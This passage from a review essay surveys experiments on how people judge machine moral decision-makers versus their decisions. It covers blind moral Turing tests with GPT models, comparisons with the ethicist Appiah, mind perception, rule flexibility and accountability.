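The preference for human decisions is small and somewhat uncertain. The result for fairness is borderline in the main analysis, and both differences shrink when Chugunova and Luhan pool all the ratings instead of comparing ratings within each person. Neither difference is reliable in one of the pooled analyses. Only about twenty participants acted as human decision-makers, and they tended to divide tokens more equally than the people in the survey. The adjustments should correct for most of this but may miss something about how those twenty people decided.

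The decision itself affected people's reactions far more than whether a human or the algorithm had made it. People tolerated decisions that departed from their own idea of fairness as long as they followed some recognisable principle, such as sharing everything equally, or evening out luck while letting people keep what they had earned through effort and talent. They reacted badly to decisions that followed no principle, such as sharing out the rewards of effort but letting the winner of the coin toss keep everything. They rated such decisions 0.78 points lower for satisfaction and 1.38 points lower for fairness, whether a human or the algorithm had made them.

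The algorithm made 13% of its decisions in this inconsistent way, compared with 3% for the humans, because it decided on each kind of token separately. The quarter-point difference already allows for this. But participants saw the decisions one after another, so an early inconsistent decision might have lowered their opinion of the algorithm's later ones. They also could not choose again after seeing the results. Perhaps they wanted the algorithm at first, found it disappointing and would have picked a human the next time. In that case, the two judgments were linked but made at different times.

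The choice of decider is also a loose measure of whether people consider a machine eligible to decide. Participants picked who would divide a few euros of their own money, which doesn't commit them to a view about who *should* make such decisions. The algorithm drew on the opinions of several hundred people, while the alternative was one anonymous student, so some participants may have seen the algorithm as a way of consulting a crowd. Chugunova and Luhan found that people's attitudes to risk did not predict their choice, which counts against the idea that they were simply avoiding the risk of relying on one person's judgment.

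People who thought that humans are better than AI at making fair decisions were more likely to choose a human, but the link was weak.

### How few experiments measure both judgments

The evidence that bears most directly on this question is thin. Bigman and Gray's experiments found the largest effects but did not ask participants to judge the decision separately. Myers and Everett collected both kinds of judgment from the same people, but they measured trust in an adviser rather than acceptance of a decision-maker. Chugunova and Luhan come closest to the ideal test, but the reversal they found depends on a difference of a quarter of a point. The source-blind test by Garcia and colleagues did not measure eligibility.

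Political scientists make a related distinction between *input* legitimacy, which a decision procedure has if citizens can influence it, and *output* legitimacy, which it has if it produces the results people want. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, measured both for decisions about energy policy. Participants rated decisions by humans alone slightly higher in input legitimacy than decisions by humans together with AI, but there was no detectable difference in output legitimacy. This is what one would expect if people can object to how a machine takes part in a decision without thinking the result is worse. However, having a say in a decision is only one reason to accept or reject whoever makes it, and this comparison included no decisions made by AI alone.

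Some results suggest a closer link between the two judgments. In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, 34 participants made their own choices in driving dilemmas and rated the acceptability of an AI that made either the same choice or a different one. They rated the AI far more acceptable when it agreed with them, an effect about twice as large as any of Bigman and Gray's. The effect may be larger partly because the study had no human driver for comparison, so the AI's choices were the main thing that varied. It is also unclear whether people who rate an AI's "acceptability" right after seeing its choice are rating the AI or the choice.

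Similarly, *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* reports an experiment in which participants' acceptance of a judgment depended on what the AI and the human had each concluded. Participants showed neither a general preference for AI judgments nor a general distrust of them.

This evidence suggests that whether people accept a machine as a decision-maker is partly, but not completely, separate from whether they approve of its decisions. Good outcomes, a good track record and advice that people agree with all improve a machine's standing, sometimes by a lot. But people often still prefer a human decision-maker who has done equally well, and in Chugunova and Luhan's experiment they preferred the algorithm as decision-maker without preferring its decisions. There is reasonably strong evidence that approval of one decision doesn't make a machine acceptable. The evidence is much weaker that people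 would reject a machine whose decisions they expected always to approve of, because no experiment here has put them in that position.

*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment registered in 2026, comes closer to doing so. The plan is to present about 1,500 US adults with an AI that acts as a judge or controls weapons, either alone or under human oversight, and measure how well it would have to perform before they accepted it. Anyone who rejected the AI at every level of performance would be objecting to the AI as a decision-maker rather than to its mistakes.

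## How do people rate moral judgments when they do not know a machine wrote them?

When people know that a machine made a moral judgment, their rating of it may include their opinion of machines, as may have happened with the students in Zhang and colleagues' study and the AI at the trolley switch. A source-blind test avoids this by hiding who wrote a judgment until people have rated it. If the same paragraph scores lower once readers learn that a machine wrote it, the drop must come from what they think of the writer, because the words haven't changed.

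Readers in a blind test usually assume that a person wrote the text unless they have a reason to be suspicious, so they give a machine's paragraph the credit they would normally give a person. Some researchers rely on this assumption and don't mention machines until the ratings are finished. Others tell participants at the start that a machine wrote some of the texts and let them guess which ones. Those participants may look for signs of a machine as they read, and their feelings about machines can affect their ratings of any text they think a machine wrote.

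### GPT-4 and the philosophy students

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 286 US adults read and rate ten pairs of short passages, and did not mention machines until the ratings were over. Both passages in a pair explained why one person's bad behaviour was or wasn't wrong. Five of the acts were moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. A student on an introductory philosophy course wrote one passage in each pair, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the other. The researchers picked the best answers from 68 students but used GPT-4's first answer to each question.

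On the robbery, the student wrote that the man "robbed a hard-working person of their money just to feed his addiction". GPT-4's answer described "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy". Both condemn the robbery, so participants were comparing explanations more than verdicts.

For each pair, participants picked the better response on ten qualities or stated no preference. Over the ten pairs, the average participant picked GPT-4's response about three more times than the student's for intelligence, two more times for agreement and one more time for virtue. Participants also favoured GPT-4's responses on rationality, trustworthiness and fairness, and more often thought their writer seemed the better person. There was no reliable difference on compassion, emotion or bias. Aharoni and colleagues call the overall effect large, but their statistic measures how consistently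 participants favoured GPT-4, not by how much. A participant with a lead of two, for example, could have picked GPT-4 five times, the student three times and neither twice.

When the researchers then asked who had written the passages, only seven participants suggested an AI, so prejudice against machines can hardly have affected the ratings.

Participants next learned that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, and tried to identify it. They were right about 71% of the time, although the researchers had predicted they would do no better than guessing. Aharoni and colleagues think people may have recognised GPT-4's answers because the answers seemed better. Participants had already judged one passage in each pair to be more intelligent and more rational, and could use that impression as a clue. In their comments, 68% mentioned at least once that the passage they attributed to the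 computer seemed more rational or less emotional.

The same data give some reason to doubt that quality was the main clue. GPT-4's lead in quality was larger for moral offences than for breaches of convention, yet participants were slightly better at spotting its answers about conventions (73% against 70%). If quality had been the main clue, one would expect the opposite. Participants could also have recognised GPT-4's answers by their style or length without thinking them better. About 70% mentioned word choice and the same share mentioned length, and GPT-4's answers were on average a quarter longer than the students'.

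At the end of the survey, the same participants rated how willing they were to consider asking an AI for moral advice, averaging 2.38 out of 5. They also thought it fairly unlikely that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence (2.62), although they had just preferred a computer's moral explanations to a human's.

### When readers suspect a machine

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, told participants from the start that they would be reading both human and AI answers. The answers concerned 60 scenarios of three kinds:

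- non-moral choices, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer;
- impersonal dilemmas, such as the trolley problem;
- personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge dilemma.

Thirty people answered yes or no to each scenario and explained why. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, davinci-002 and the newer davinci-003, each did the same thirty times. Another 153 people, split into two groups, then rated about 45 answers each. One group saw human answers mixed with the older model's, and the other saw them mixed with the newer model's. The raters guessed the source of every answer, with a small bonus for correct guesses, and judged the verdict and the explanation separately. They guessed correctly 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one.

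Since about a third of the guesses were wrong, the researchers could compare agreement with human and machine answers in two ways, grouping the same ratings by who actually wrote each answer or by who the rater thought wrote it. If a rater agrees with a machine's answer but thinks a person wrote it, that counts as agreement with a machine in the first grouping and with a human in the second.

The table shows whose answers the raters agreed with more, with Cohen's *d* for each difference.

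| Scenarios | Sorted by true source | Sorted by belief |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | Human (0.58) | Human (0.67) |
| Impersonal dilemmas | No reliable difference | Human (0.31) |
| Personal dilemmas | Machine (0.49) | Human (0.50) |
| Personal, older model only | No reliable difference | Human (0.84) |
| Personal, newer model only | Machine (0.67) | No reliable difference |

The apparent paradox in the third row comes from combining two groups of raters, which the last two rows show separately. Those who read the newer model's answers clearly preferred them and showed no reliable prejudice, while those who read the older model's answers were prejudiced but had no reliable preference for them. The evidence that the same people hold both the preference and the prejudice is therefore weaker than the combined figures suggest.

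Grouping ratings by whether raters believed a machine wrote the answer also can't show that this belief lowered agreement, because raters formed the belief themselves. Someone who finds an answer repellent may decide afterwards that a machine wrote it. Garcia and colleagues consider a similar explanation, that people credit answers they like to their own group, humans. The content of an answer could also have led raters both to disagree with it and to think a machine wrote it. Raters tended to disagree with explanations that used words typical of cost-benefit reasoning, such as "lives" and "save", and in one set of texts they took such words as a sign of AI.

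Nor is it certain that people preferred the newer model's *reasoning*. The agreement score averages agreement with the verdict and agreement with the explanation, and in personal dilemmas davinci-003 endorsed the utilitarian choice less often than the human respondents did. Raters who opposed pushing people off bridges would have agreed with it more for that reason alone. (The 2024 preprint by Garcia and colleagues described the models as much more utilitarian than humans in these dilemmas. The 2026 version reports that they were not.)

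### Advice from a professional ethicist

An expert is a more demanding comparison than undergraduates or paid survey participants. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist", an advice column in the *New York Times*. In an earlier study for the same paper, people had rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of other members of the public. In the comparison with Appiah, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from the column and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. Nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

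The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with caution because the column's questions are so difficult. Raters without training in ethics may overlook a subtle mistake. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that the period covered by GPT-4o's training data overlaps at least partly with the dates of the columns, so the model may have learned from some of Appiah's replies.

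Meincke and colleagues avoided this by using GPT-4 and 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release. They also recruited better-qualified raters, including clergy, academics who work on ethics, and MBA students. When raters saw one piece of advice at a time without knowing its source, they found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful. When they saw both side by side, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The preference was clearest among people recruited online (59.6%). The experts chose GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time, but only eleven of them made this comparison, so the figure shows little more than that they didn't strongly prefer Appiah's.

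For the main experiment, the researchers assigned 642 people at random to one of three conditions. Each person considered five of the dilemmas.

| What participants saw | What they chose | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whether to get advice from a human expert or an AI | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with sources | The more useful advice | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without sources | The more useful advice | 53.7% |

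The last two rows give the cleanest measurement so far of how knowing that a machine wrote the advice affects people's preference for it. The advice was identical, and the researchers controlled which readers knew its source. Revealing the source reduced the share of choices favouring the AI's advice by about seven percentage points. The effect is real but small, and nearly half of the choices still favoured the AI's advice when readers knew its source.

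The 19-point gap between the first two rows is harder to interpret because the question changed along with the information. People in the first condition chose an adviser, while people in the second chose between pieces of advice. Meincke and colleagues regard this as a limitation, since they wanted to know whether seeing good advice makes people less averse to AI. But the gap at least suggests that people judge a decision-maker differently from its decisions. They mostly rejected the AI when asked whom they wanted to hear from, but were almost evenly divided when asked which advice was more useful.

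In four of the twenty dilemmas, people chose the AI less often after reading its advice. These dilemmas were among the less emotional ones, such as whether one may move beach gear left unattended, and in them Appiah had given a definite instruction while GPT-4's advice was abstract. Garcia and colleagues' raters also preferred human answers when little was at stake.

All these models are now old. Even the tests published in 2026 used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, and none of the tests here used a model from 2025 or 2026. Their percentages are therefore best treated as historical. A newer model might give better advice and so gain a larger lead, or its style might be easier to recognise, as davinci-003's was than davinci-002's. Still, the results show that people already rated machine-written moral judgments as highly as human ones several model generations ago.

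### Whether fluent prose explains the ratings

Language models write orderly paragraphs without careless mistakes, and readers may take this for moral insight. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the high ratings to style.

As precautions, Aharoni and colleagues corrected the grammar of both sets of passages, limited GPT-4 to 600 characters per answer and removed phrases such as "in my opinion", with which it began almost every answer. They left the remaining differences in length and wording so that the passages would resemble what people normally get from a chatbot. This makes the result more realistic, but the experiment can't separate the effect of what GPT-4 argued from the effect of how well it wrote.

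Garcia and colleagues tested this more directly by having GPT-3.5 rewrite the older model's answers to be shorter, with a few typing errors and in imitation of human examples. The "humanized" answers no longer differed from the human ones in length or number of errors. When another 77 people rated them, the share of correct guesses about the source fell below 60%. It stayed above chance, partly because humans still wrote "I" more often.

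In personal dilemmas, these raters agreed about equally with human and machine answers. Garcia and colleagues take this as a sign that linguistic quality had helped the machine's answers before. However, the older model had no reliable advantage even before the rewriting, and they did not rewrite the answers of the newer model, which had a clear advantage. Rewriting may also have removed some good arguments. In the original answers, length, typing errors and use of the first person did not predict whether raters agreed, which counts against the idea that tidy prose alone persuades people.

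After the rewriting, raters were worse at identifying which answers a machine had written, but they still agreed less with the answers they thought were a machine's.

Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model of style. Appiah writes for a living, so GPT-4's advice was unlikely to be rated higher merely for being better written, as it might have been against a student's. Raters still judged it about as good as Appiah's or slightly better. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the raters were judging substance and delivery together. A stricter test would have one editor rewrite the human's and the machine's arguments in the same style.

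### From a high rating to acceptance

People can prefer a paragraph in a survey without giving anything up. Changing their minds because of it is a further step, and letting its writer settle a matter that affects their lives is a larger one. The evidence on whether people change their minds comes mostly from experiments that are not source-blind.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 British participants advice about everyday dilemmas. In one, somebody has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who "holds a PhD in philosophy". Some participants read advice to keep the promise and others advice to take the money.

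The advice shifted people's answers by roughly 13 points on a 100-point scale, with no reliable difference between advice attributed to a human and advice attributed to a machine. Participants also rated the quality of the advice about the same in both cases. Yet they rated the human adviser as more reliable (57.6 versus 51.1) and, when the advice was to be generous, as more trustworthy. The same people judged both the advice and the adviser, and only their opinion of the adviser depended on whether it was a machine. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect of the label on how people responded to the advice, like the one Meincke and colleagues found when people could compare two advisers side by side.

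In another experiment, Landes and colleagues varied the reasons an AI gave for its advice. The 663 participants first gave their own opinion, then exchanged messages with the AI and read its recommendation to take the selfish option. One version gave sensible reasons, another restated the dilemma instead of giving reasons, and a third gave absurd reasons, for example that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

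Participants were no more persuaded when the AI gave sensible reasons than when it gave none, though they rated its quality and trustworthiness highest when the reasons were sensible. The version without reasons moved opinion about seven points towards selling for more, and the absurd version moved it about seven points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow a recommendation if it seems good enough, without weighing the argument for it. If so, better prose can raise a machine's ratings without making people more likely to follow its advice.

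Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that reasons did matter. They gave 165 people in Russia eighteen moral dilemmas. A control group answered alone. Some of the others joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer, and the rest heard answers from what they believed was an AI but was actually an assistant playing recordings in a synthetic voice. This is the reverse of a source-blind test, because participants took the researchers' script for a machine's own opinion. In twelve of the dilemmas, the script went against the answers most people would give.

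Lower scores on the researchers' index mean more conformity. People who heard the human majority scored 1.12, those who heard the AI give a sentence or two of ethical reasoning scored 1.23, and those who heard it give bare answers scored 1.56. One participant who heard only bare answers called the AI "simply a soulless machine". The difference between 1.12 and 1.23 could easily be due to chance, but groups of about forty people are too small to establish that the AI and the majority were equally influential.

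People also seem to have conformed in different ways. In the group with the human majority, 56% of participants' spoken answers differed from the ones they wrote privately. In the group that heard the AI's reasons, only 2.6% did, so any influence the AI had apparently extended to people's private judgments. The direction of that influence is less clear, because Venerina and colleagues describe the scripted answers as deontological but suggest in their discussion that the AI made people more utilitarian.

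Answer length could explain why their result differs from Landes and colleagues'. In the laptop experiment, the version without reasons was as long as the others, but the Russian participants heard either a bare answer or an answer with a principle. The extra length may have made the AI sound competent, regardless of how good the principle was.

Neither experiment involved relying on the machine afterwards, but another, published in 2026, touched on whether people would. Participants questioned Delphi, an AI system trained to answer moral questions, through either a humanlike robot or a web page. They all knew they were dealing with a machine, yet they gave it high scores for moral competence and regarded it as trustworthy, so prejudice against machines evidently doesn't prevent a high rating. They faulted Delphi for not justifying its answers, and despite their high ratings they were hesitant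 to rely on such systems in future.

No one in these experiments bore the consequences of the machine's answer. Chugunova and Luhan's participants did have money at stake, because an algorithm or a person redistributed their earnings, but they learned which had made each decision before they rated it. Repeating that experiment without revealing who made each decision would show whether people still prefer the human decisions.

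## Why might people reject the decision-maker but not the decision?

If people approve of a decision but not of the machine that made it, their reason must count against only the machine. Many reasons for distrusting machines count against both. For example, someone who thinks that CompNet, the parole computer, misreads prisoners' files has a reason to keep it from deciding parole cases, but also a reason to doubt every release it orders.

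Five other explanations could account for a gap between the two judgments, and all five could apply to the same person. The table shows where each predicts the strongest objection to the machine and how each should affect ratings of a good decision.

| Reason for rejecting the machine | Strongest objection | Effect on the rating of a good decision |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks a mind | Decisions that seem to need understanding or compassion | None, if people judge only the choice and its result |
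| It can't depart from a rule | Unusual cases | None in an ordinary case |
| It weighs only consequences | Trade-offs between people's interests | Lower, if the choice looks calculated |
| Nobody can answer for it | Decisions that may do harm | None |
| One good decision says little about the next | Long series of decisions | None |

### How much of the gap perceived mind explains

Bigman and Gray think people reject machines partly because machines seem to lack a complete mind. In their parole experiment, participants saw CompNet as moderately able to think (2.73 out of 5 for agency) but almost unable to feel (1.20 for experience). The committee scored 3.88 for agency and 3.70 for experience.

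Bigman and Gray tested their explanation with *mediation analysis*. The analysis first estimates how much less agency people see in the computer than in the committee. It then estimates how much acceptance rises with perceived agency among people who read about the same decider. Multiplying the two numbers gives the part of the gap in acceptance that agency could account for. The analysis repeats these steps for experience, and the rest of the gap is the part that neither explains.

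The table shows the results of all six analyses, converted to points on the five-point permissibility scale. A negative remainder means the machine would have scored slightly higher than the human if people had seen equal minds in both. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Story | Gap | Through agency | Through experience | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
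| Surgery, child dies | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Surgery, child recovers | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Missile kills four children | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Same, no mention of compassion | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Missile, good or bad outcome | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The part of the aversion mediated by perceived agency is statistically significant in all six experiments, and the part mediated by perceived experience is significant in all but the one where the child recovers. The rest of the aversion is significant only in the parole experiment and the last missile experiment. Taken at face value, these results suggest that perceived mind accounts for most of the aversion.

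The agency and experience figures in the parole row may be swapped. Bigman and Gray report a standard error, which measures uncertainty, of 0.13 for agency and 0.04 for experience, but in the other five experiments the estimate for experience is always less certain than the one for agency. If Bigman and Gray did swap the labels, experience accounts for about half of the parole gap and agency for little of it.

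### Why the analysis doesn't prove a cause

Bigman and Gray randomly assigned participants to a human or a machine decision-maker, but they could not assign how much mind each participant saw in it. People who see more mind in a computer may differ in other ways, such as being keener on technology, and this could be why they accept it more readily.

The order of the questions is another problem. In the surgery and missile stories, participants rated the decider's acceptability first and its mind afterwards, so some may have given a machine a lower mind rating because they had just rejected it. The missile story provides direct evidence that judging the decision can affect how much mind people perceive. Participants rated the decider's mind at 2.89 on average when the missile killed the terrorist and 2.56 when it killed four children, although the decider and its choice were the same.

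Ratings of CompNet's experience also hardly varied in that experiment. They averaged 1.10 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so nearly everyone gave the lowest score or close to it. The estimated link between experience and acceptance therefore comes almost entirely from people who rated Colonel Jones, and it can't show whether people would accept a machine that seemed able to feel.

A better test is to vary how much mind people see in the decision-maker. In a further experiment with 485 participants, Bigman and Gray described Colonel Jones as high or low in agency and high or low in experience. Participants found him more acceptable when he was high in agency than when he was low (3.27 against 2.71), and when he was high in experience than when he was low (3.24 against 2.76). Both dimensions affect whether people accept a *human* decision-maker, though people may also expect a colonel who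 can't plan or feel to choose badly.

### Giving the machine feelings

Bigman and Gray tried the same with a machine. They had 240 people listen to a recording of HealthComp, the computer that decides about Jason's surgery. In one version it spoke in an expressionless voice and said it had no emotions. In the other it spoke expressively and said it could experience emotions.

The expressive version of HealthComp raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but acceptance rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which could be due to chance. The mediation analysis would predict a much larger gain, just over half a point, because participants who saw more mind in HealthComp found it more acceptable.

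Bigman and Gray suggest that the expressive machine also unnerved people, as in the uncanny valley, which cancelled the gain, but they did not measure unease. A simpler possibility is that the correlation exaggerates the effect of perceived mind on acceptance. The manipulation was fairly weak, because participants in the surgery stories rated Dr. Jones about 4 for experience. Nobody has yet tested a machine that people believe can feel as a doctor does.

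Such a test may be difficult to arrange, because fluent conversation evidently isn't enough to make people think a machine has feelings. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) found in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* that people rated ChatGPT as no more capable of feeling pleasure and pain than a rock.

*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao, published as *Not warm or cold, but appropriate*. In the experiment, 447 people in China exchanged twenty turns with a chatbot about personal stress. The chatbot was supportive and used emojis with some people, and was formal and efficient with others. It then responded to a moral dilemma, either accepting harm to one person for the sake of others or refusing to cause harm.

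The warm style alone did little to make people see moral emotion in the chatbot, and the competent style alone did little to make them see moral agency. The effect of each depended on the dilemma. When nobody's life was at risk, people tended to see more moral emotion in the warm chatbot and to trust it more. In life-or-death cases, they saw more agency and more emotion in the competent one, particularly when it recommended the sacrifice. How much of a moral mind people see in a machine therefore depends partly on what it decides and how that decision fits the situation, rather than being settled before they judge its decisions.

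### Agency changes how people judge the act

The evidence above concerns the decision-maker. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) tested whether perceived mind also affects judgments of what a machine does. The 625 UK participants read about Alice, who was either a human or one of four machines described as having high or low agency and high or low experience. They then rated how wrong, harmful and intentional Alice's behaviour was in nine stories. In one, she swerves to avoid a falling tree and seriously injures a pedestrian. In another, an audit reveals that she consistently gives women lower raises.

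The researchers fitted formulas that predict perceived wrongness (*W*) from perceived harm (*H*) and perceived intention (*I*). Harm and intention run from 0 to 1:

- human: *W* = 0.161 + 0.204*H* + 0.372*I* + 0.226*HI*
- machine with high agency: *W* = 0.198 + 0.215*H* + 0.222*I* + 0.310*HI*
- machine with low agency: *W* = 0.198 + 0.380*H* + 0.222*I*

Take an accident that does the greatest possible harm without any intention, so that *H* is 1 and *I* is 0. The formulas give a wrongness of 0.37 for the human, 0.41 for the high-agency machine and 0.58 for the low-agency machine. Describing the machine as able to plan and act removed most of the extra condemnation. Over all combinations of harm and intention, the average distance between the human and machine formulas fell from 0.068 to 0.030. Experience had no effect that appeared in both of the statistical models the researchers used. (The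 formulas leave out every term that was not reliable in both, so they are a simplification.)

This seems to conflict with the experiment on Colonel Jones, where experience mattered almost as much as agency. But Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo asked how wrong an act was, while Bigman and Gray asked who should decide. People may think that a decision-maker needs to be able to feel, yet pay little attention to that ability when they judge what it did. If so, a lack of experience would make people less willing to accept the machine without changing how they judge its decisions, which could explain the gap. A lack of agency would affect both. The weak point in this argument is that HealthComp's expressive voice made it seem more capable of feeling but not reliably more acceptable.

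### When a human chooses selfishly

*Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) measured people's acceptance of a decision-maker before and after they learned what it chose. It also measured perceived moral agency, which it defines as the capacity to understand moral norms, act on them and take responsibility.

In their second experiment, 269 people in China read about a car that another vehicle has hit from behind on a cliff road. The car can stay in its lane and kill two pedestrians, or swerve off the cliff and kill its driver. Either the driver (Mr. Y) or an equally skilled autonomous system makes the choice.

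Before the choice, participants accepted Mr. Y far more readily than the system (4.00 versus 2.27 out of 5). The gap halved afterwards (3.50 versus 2.65). Most of the change came from participants who read that Mr. Y had saved himself. Their acceptance of him fell from 4.03 to 2.92, close to the 2.77 they gave a system that made the same choice.

Perceived moral agency followed a similar pattern. Mr. Y scored 4.34 if he sacrificed himself and 2.68 if he ran down the pedestrians. The system scored 3.30 if it sacrificed the driver and 2.80, slightly higher than Mr. Y, if it ran down the pedestrians. The human therefore rated above the system only when he sacrificed himself.

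Dong and colleagues also found that participants who saw more moral agency in the decider were less likely to lower their rating of it after learning the choice. They found this link in the cliff experiment but not in their first experiment, where all the potential victims were pedestrians. Participants rated moral agency last in both experiments, so they may again have adjusted that rating to fit what they had already concluded.

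### Freedom to make an exception

People may also want a human to decide because a human can ignore a rule when it produces an unfair result. Two laboratory experiments at a technical university in early 2020 separated the desire for this discretion from a preference for humans as such.

Participants acting as workers earned money in pairs by dragging sliders to the exact middle of a scale. The computer then doubled the earnings of one randomly chosen worker in each pair, which gave the two a reason to disagree about how to share the total. Other participants, the deciders, each picked one of six rules for sharing it, based on principles such as reward for merit, equal shares and winner takes all. A lottery selected one of the deciders' choices, and the workers did not learn which until the end.

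Before starting work, each worker could pay ten cents to choose whether a human or a computer would apply the rule. The computer always applied it. In the first experiment, the human was free to replace the rule after seeing what each worker had earned. In the second, the human would lose a €10 payment for doing so.

| Human on offer | Chose the human | Chose the computer | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
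| Free to change the rule | 55.0% | 18.3% | 26.7% |
| Would lose €10 for changing it | 13.8% | 19.0% | 67.2% |

In the second experiment, workers no longer preferred a human once the human had a strong reason to follow the rule. If they had simply wanted a person to decide, they should still have chosen one. The researchers conclude that people value a human's ability to depart from a rule in a particular case more than the presence of a human.

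The workers may have hoped for more than they got. Only four of the twenty deciders who were free to change the rule did so, and all four went back to the rule they had originally proposed. They seem to have done this to get their own way, not to show mercy to someone who had worked hard and earned little.

Each experiment had about sixty workers, so it could have missed a weak preference for humans, especially when workers had to pay to express it. The experiments also never offered a *computer* that could depart from the rule, so they can't show whether people want flexibility from any decider or only from a human. If any flexible decider would do, a modern AI system that considers each case individually should be more acceptable than CompNet. Yet Americans in 2025 found AI sentencing about as unacceptable as participants in 2018 found CompNet. The Americans may still picture AI as a program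 that follows fixed rules, or they may not want a machine to be the one making exceptions.

This explanation predicts that even in ordinary cases, a person can agree that the rule gave the right answer and still want someone in charge who could overrule it in a later case. The workers did not rate the final division of the money, so the experiments support only the part of the prediction about the decision-maker.

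Some specialists also dislike the uniformity of machine decisions. For *‘That’s just weird’*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025) interviewed 46 experts on autonomous vehicles, 33 of whom had direct experience of developing them. One thought that something would be lost if every vehicle followed the same algorithm in a dilemma, because human drivers would all decide differently. Another saw an advantage in uniformity, because if a town wants slower driving around a school, an operator can update every vehicle by the next day, whereas changing local drivers’ habits might take forty years.

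### Machines that only count consequences

Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, found that people expect algorithms, more than humans, to decide by maximising some measured outcome. People object to this strategy for morally relevant trade-offs, so they disapprove of algorithms making them. This explanation fits how attitudes vary with the task. A summary of the research from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business contrasts navigation, which usually has few moral implications, with deciding which patients to treat first.

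According to the Oxford Martin School, psychological research suggests that people also mistrust humans who make moral decisions by calculating costs and benefits. People may mistrust a machine before it has done anything because they assume that it calculates in this way. Myers and Everett's participants, for example, expected an AI adviser to favour the greater good.

If a doctor and a computer both choose to operate on Jason, people can assume that the doctor considered more than the odds. They could then accept the operation and object only to how the computer chose it. But the computer's method is more closely tied to the decision than its lack of feelings or inability to make exceptions. Someone who dislikes the calculation may also think less of the resulting choice, so this explanation predicts a smaller gap between judgments of the computer and judgments of its decision than the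 others do.

However, people don't seem to punish a machine for visibly choosing the best total outcome. In Dong and colleagues' first experiment, a car could stay in its lane and kill two pedestrians or swerve and kill one. Participants found the autonomous system more acceptable when it swerved (2.94 versus 2.43, averaged over the ratings before and after the choice). In Zhang and Zhao's experiment, people saw slightly more moral emotion in a chatbot that accepted the sacrifice of one person. Zhang thinks participants may have taken the chatbot's answer as concern for saving lives.

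These results are compatible with Dietvorst and Bartels, because a person can want a machine to save more lives and still object to one that considers nothing else. They suggest that people object to the strategy they assume the machine uses, not to the utilitarian choice itself. The explanation is less convincing for parole, where the decision-maker examines one prisoner's case and there may be no obvious total to maximise.

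### Nobody to answer for it

An official who decides wrongly can explain the decision, apologise or lose the job. People may refuse to give machines the same authority because a machine can do none of these things in a way that satisfies a victim. They could still approve of a good decision made by a machine, since nobody usually has to answer for a decision that everyone accepts.

People attribute some responsibility to machines, but not much. Ladak and colleagues compared several AI systems and found that people rated a Tesla with Full Self-Driving software the most morally responsible for harm, about as responsible as a chimpanzee.

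Many of the experts whom Milford and colleagues interviewed rejected the idea that the vehicle decides at all. Sixteen of them attributed its decisions to outside factors, such as its designers or training data. On this view, someone is responsible for the decision, and the problem is to find out who. Six experts worried that it is hard to trace how an automated decision came about. Milford and colleagues point out a tension, because some experts said both that programmers determine the decisions and that nobody can trace them. But the two claims may be compatible, because engineers can be responsible for a system whose individual choices they can't explain, much as an employer can be responsible for an employee's mistake.

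A lack of accountability may not always count against the machine. One expert speculated that a bereaved family might find it easier to accept a death caused by a machine, because "there isn't a face to blame".

Interviews like these show which reasons come to mind but don't measure how much each contributes. The sixteen experts raised the point themselves, and some of the others may have agreed without mentioning it. Several interviewees, however, preferred machine decisions, provided the technology was good enough, because a driver in an emergency has no time to think. One said that the human reaction is "just a reflex" and not a real decision.

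Another expert drew the opposite conclusion from the same contrast. If engineers decide in advance whom the car will hit, the death looks more intentional than one caused by a driver's reflex, which is a reason to judge the decision itself more harshly. Similarly, Chen and Xie found that approval of the mine train sacrifice fell when the story mentioned the robot's engineers. Concerns about responsibility can therefore affect how people judge either the decision-maker or the decision.

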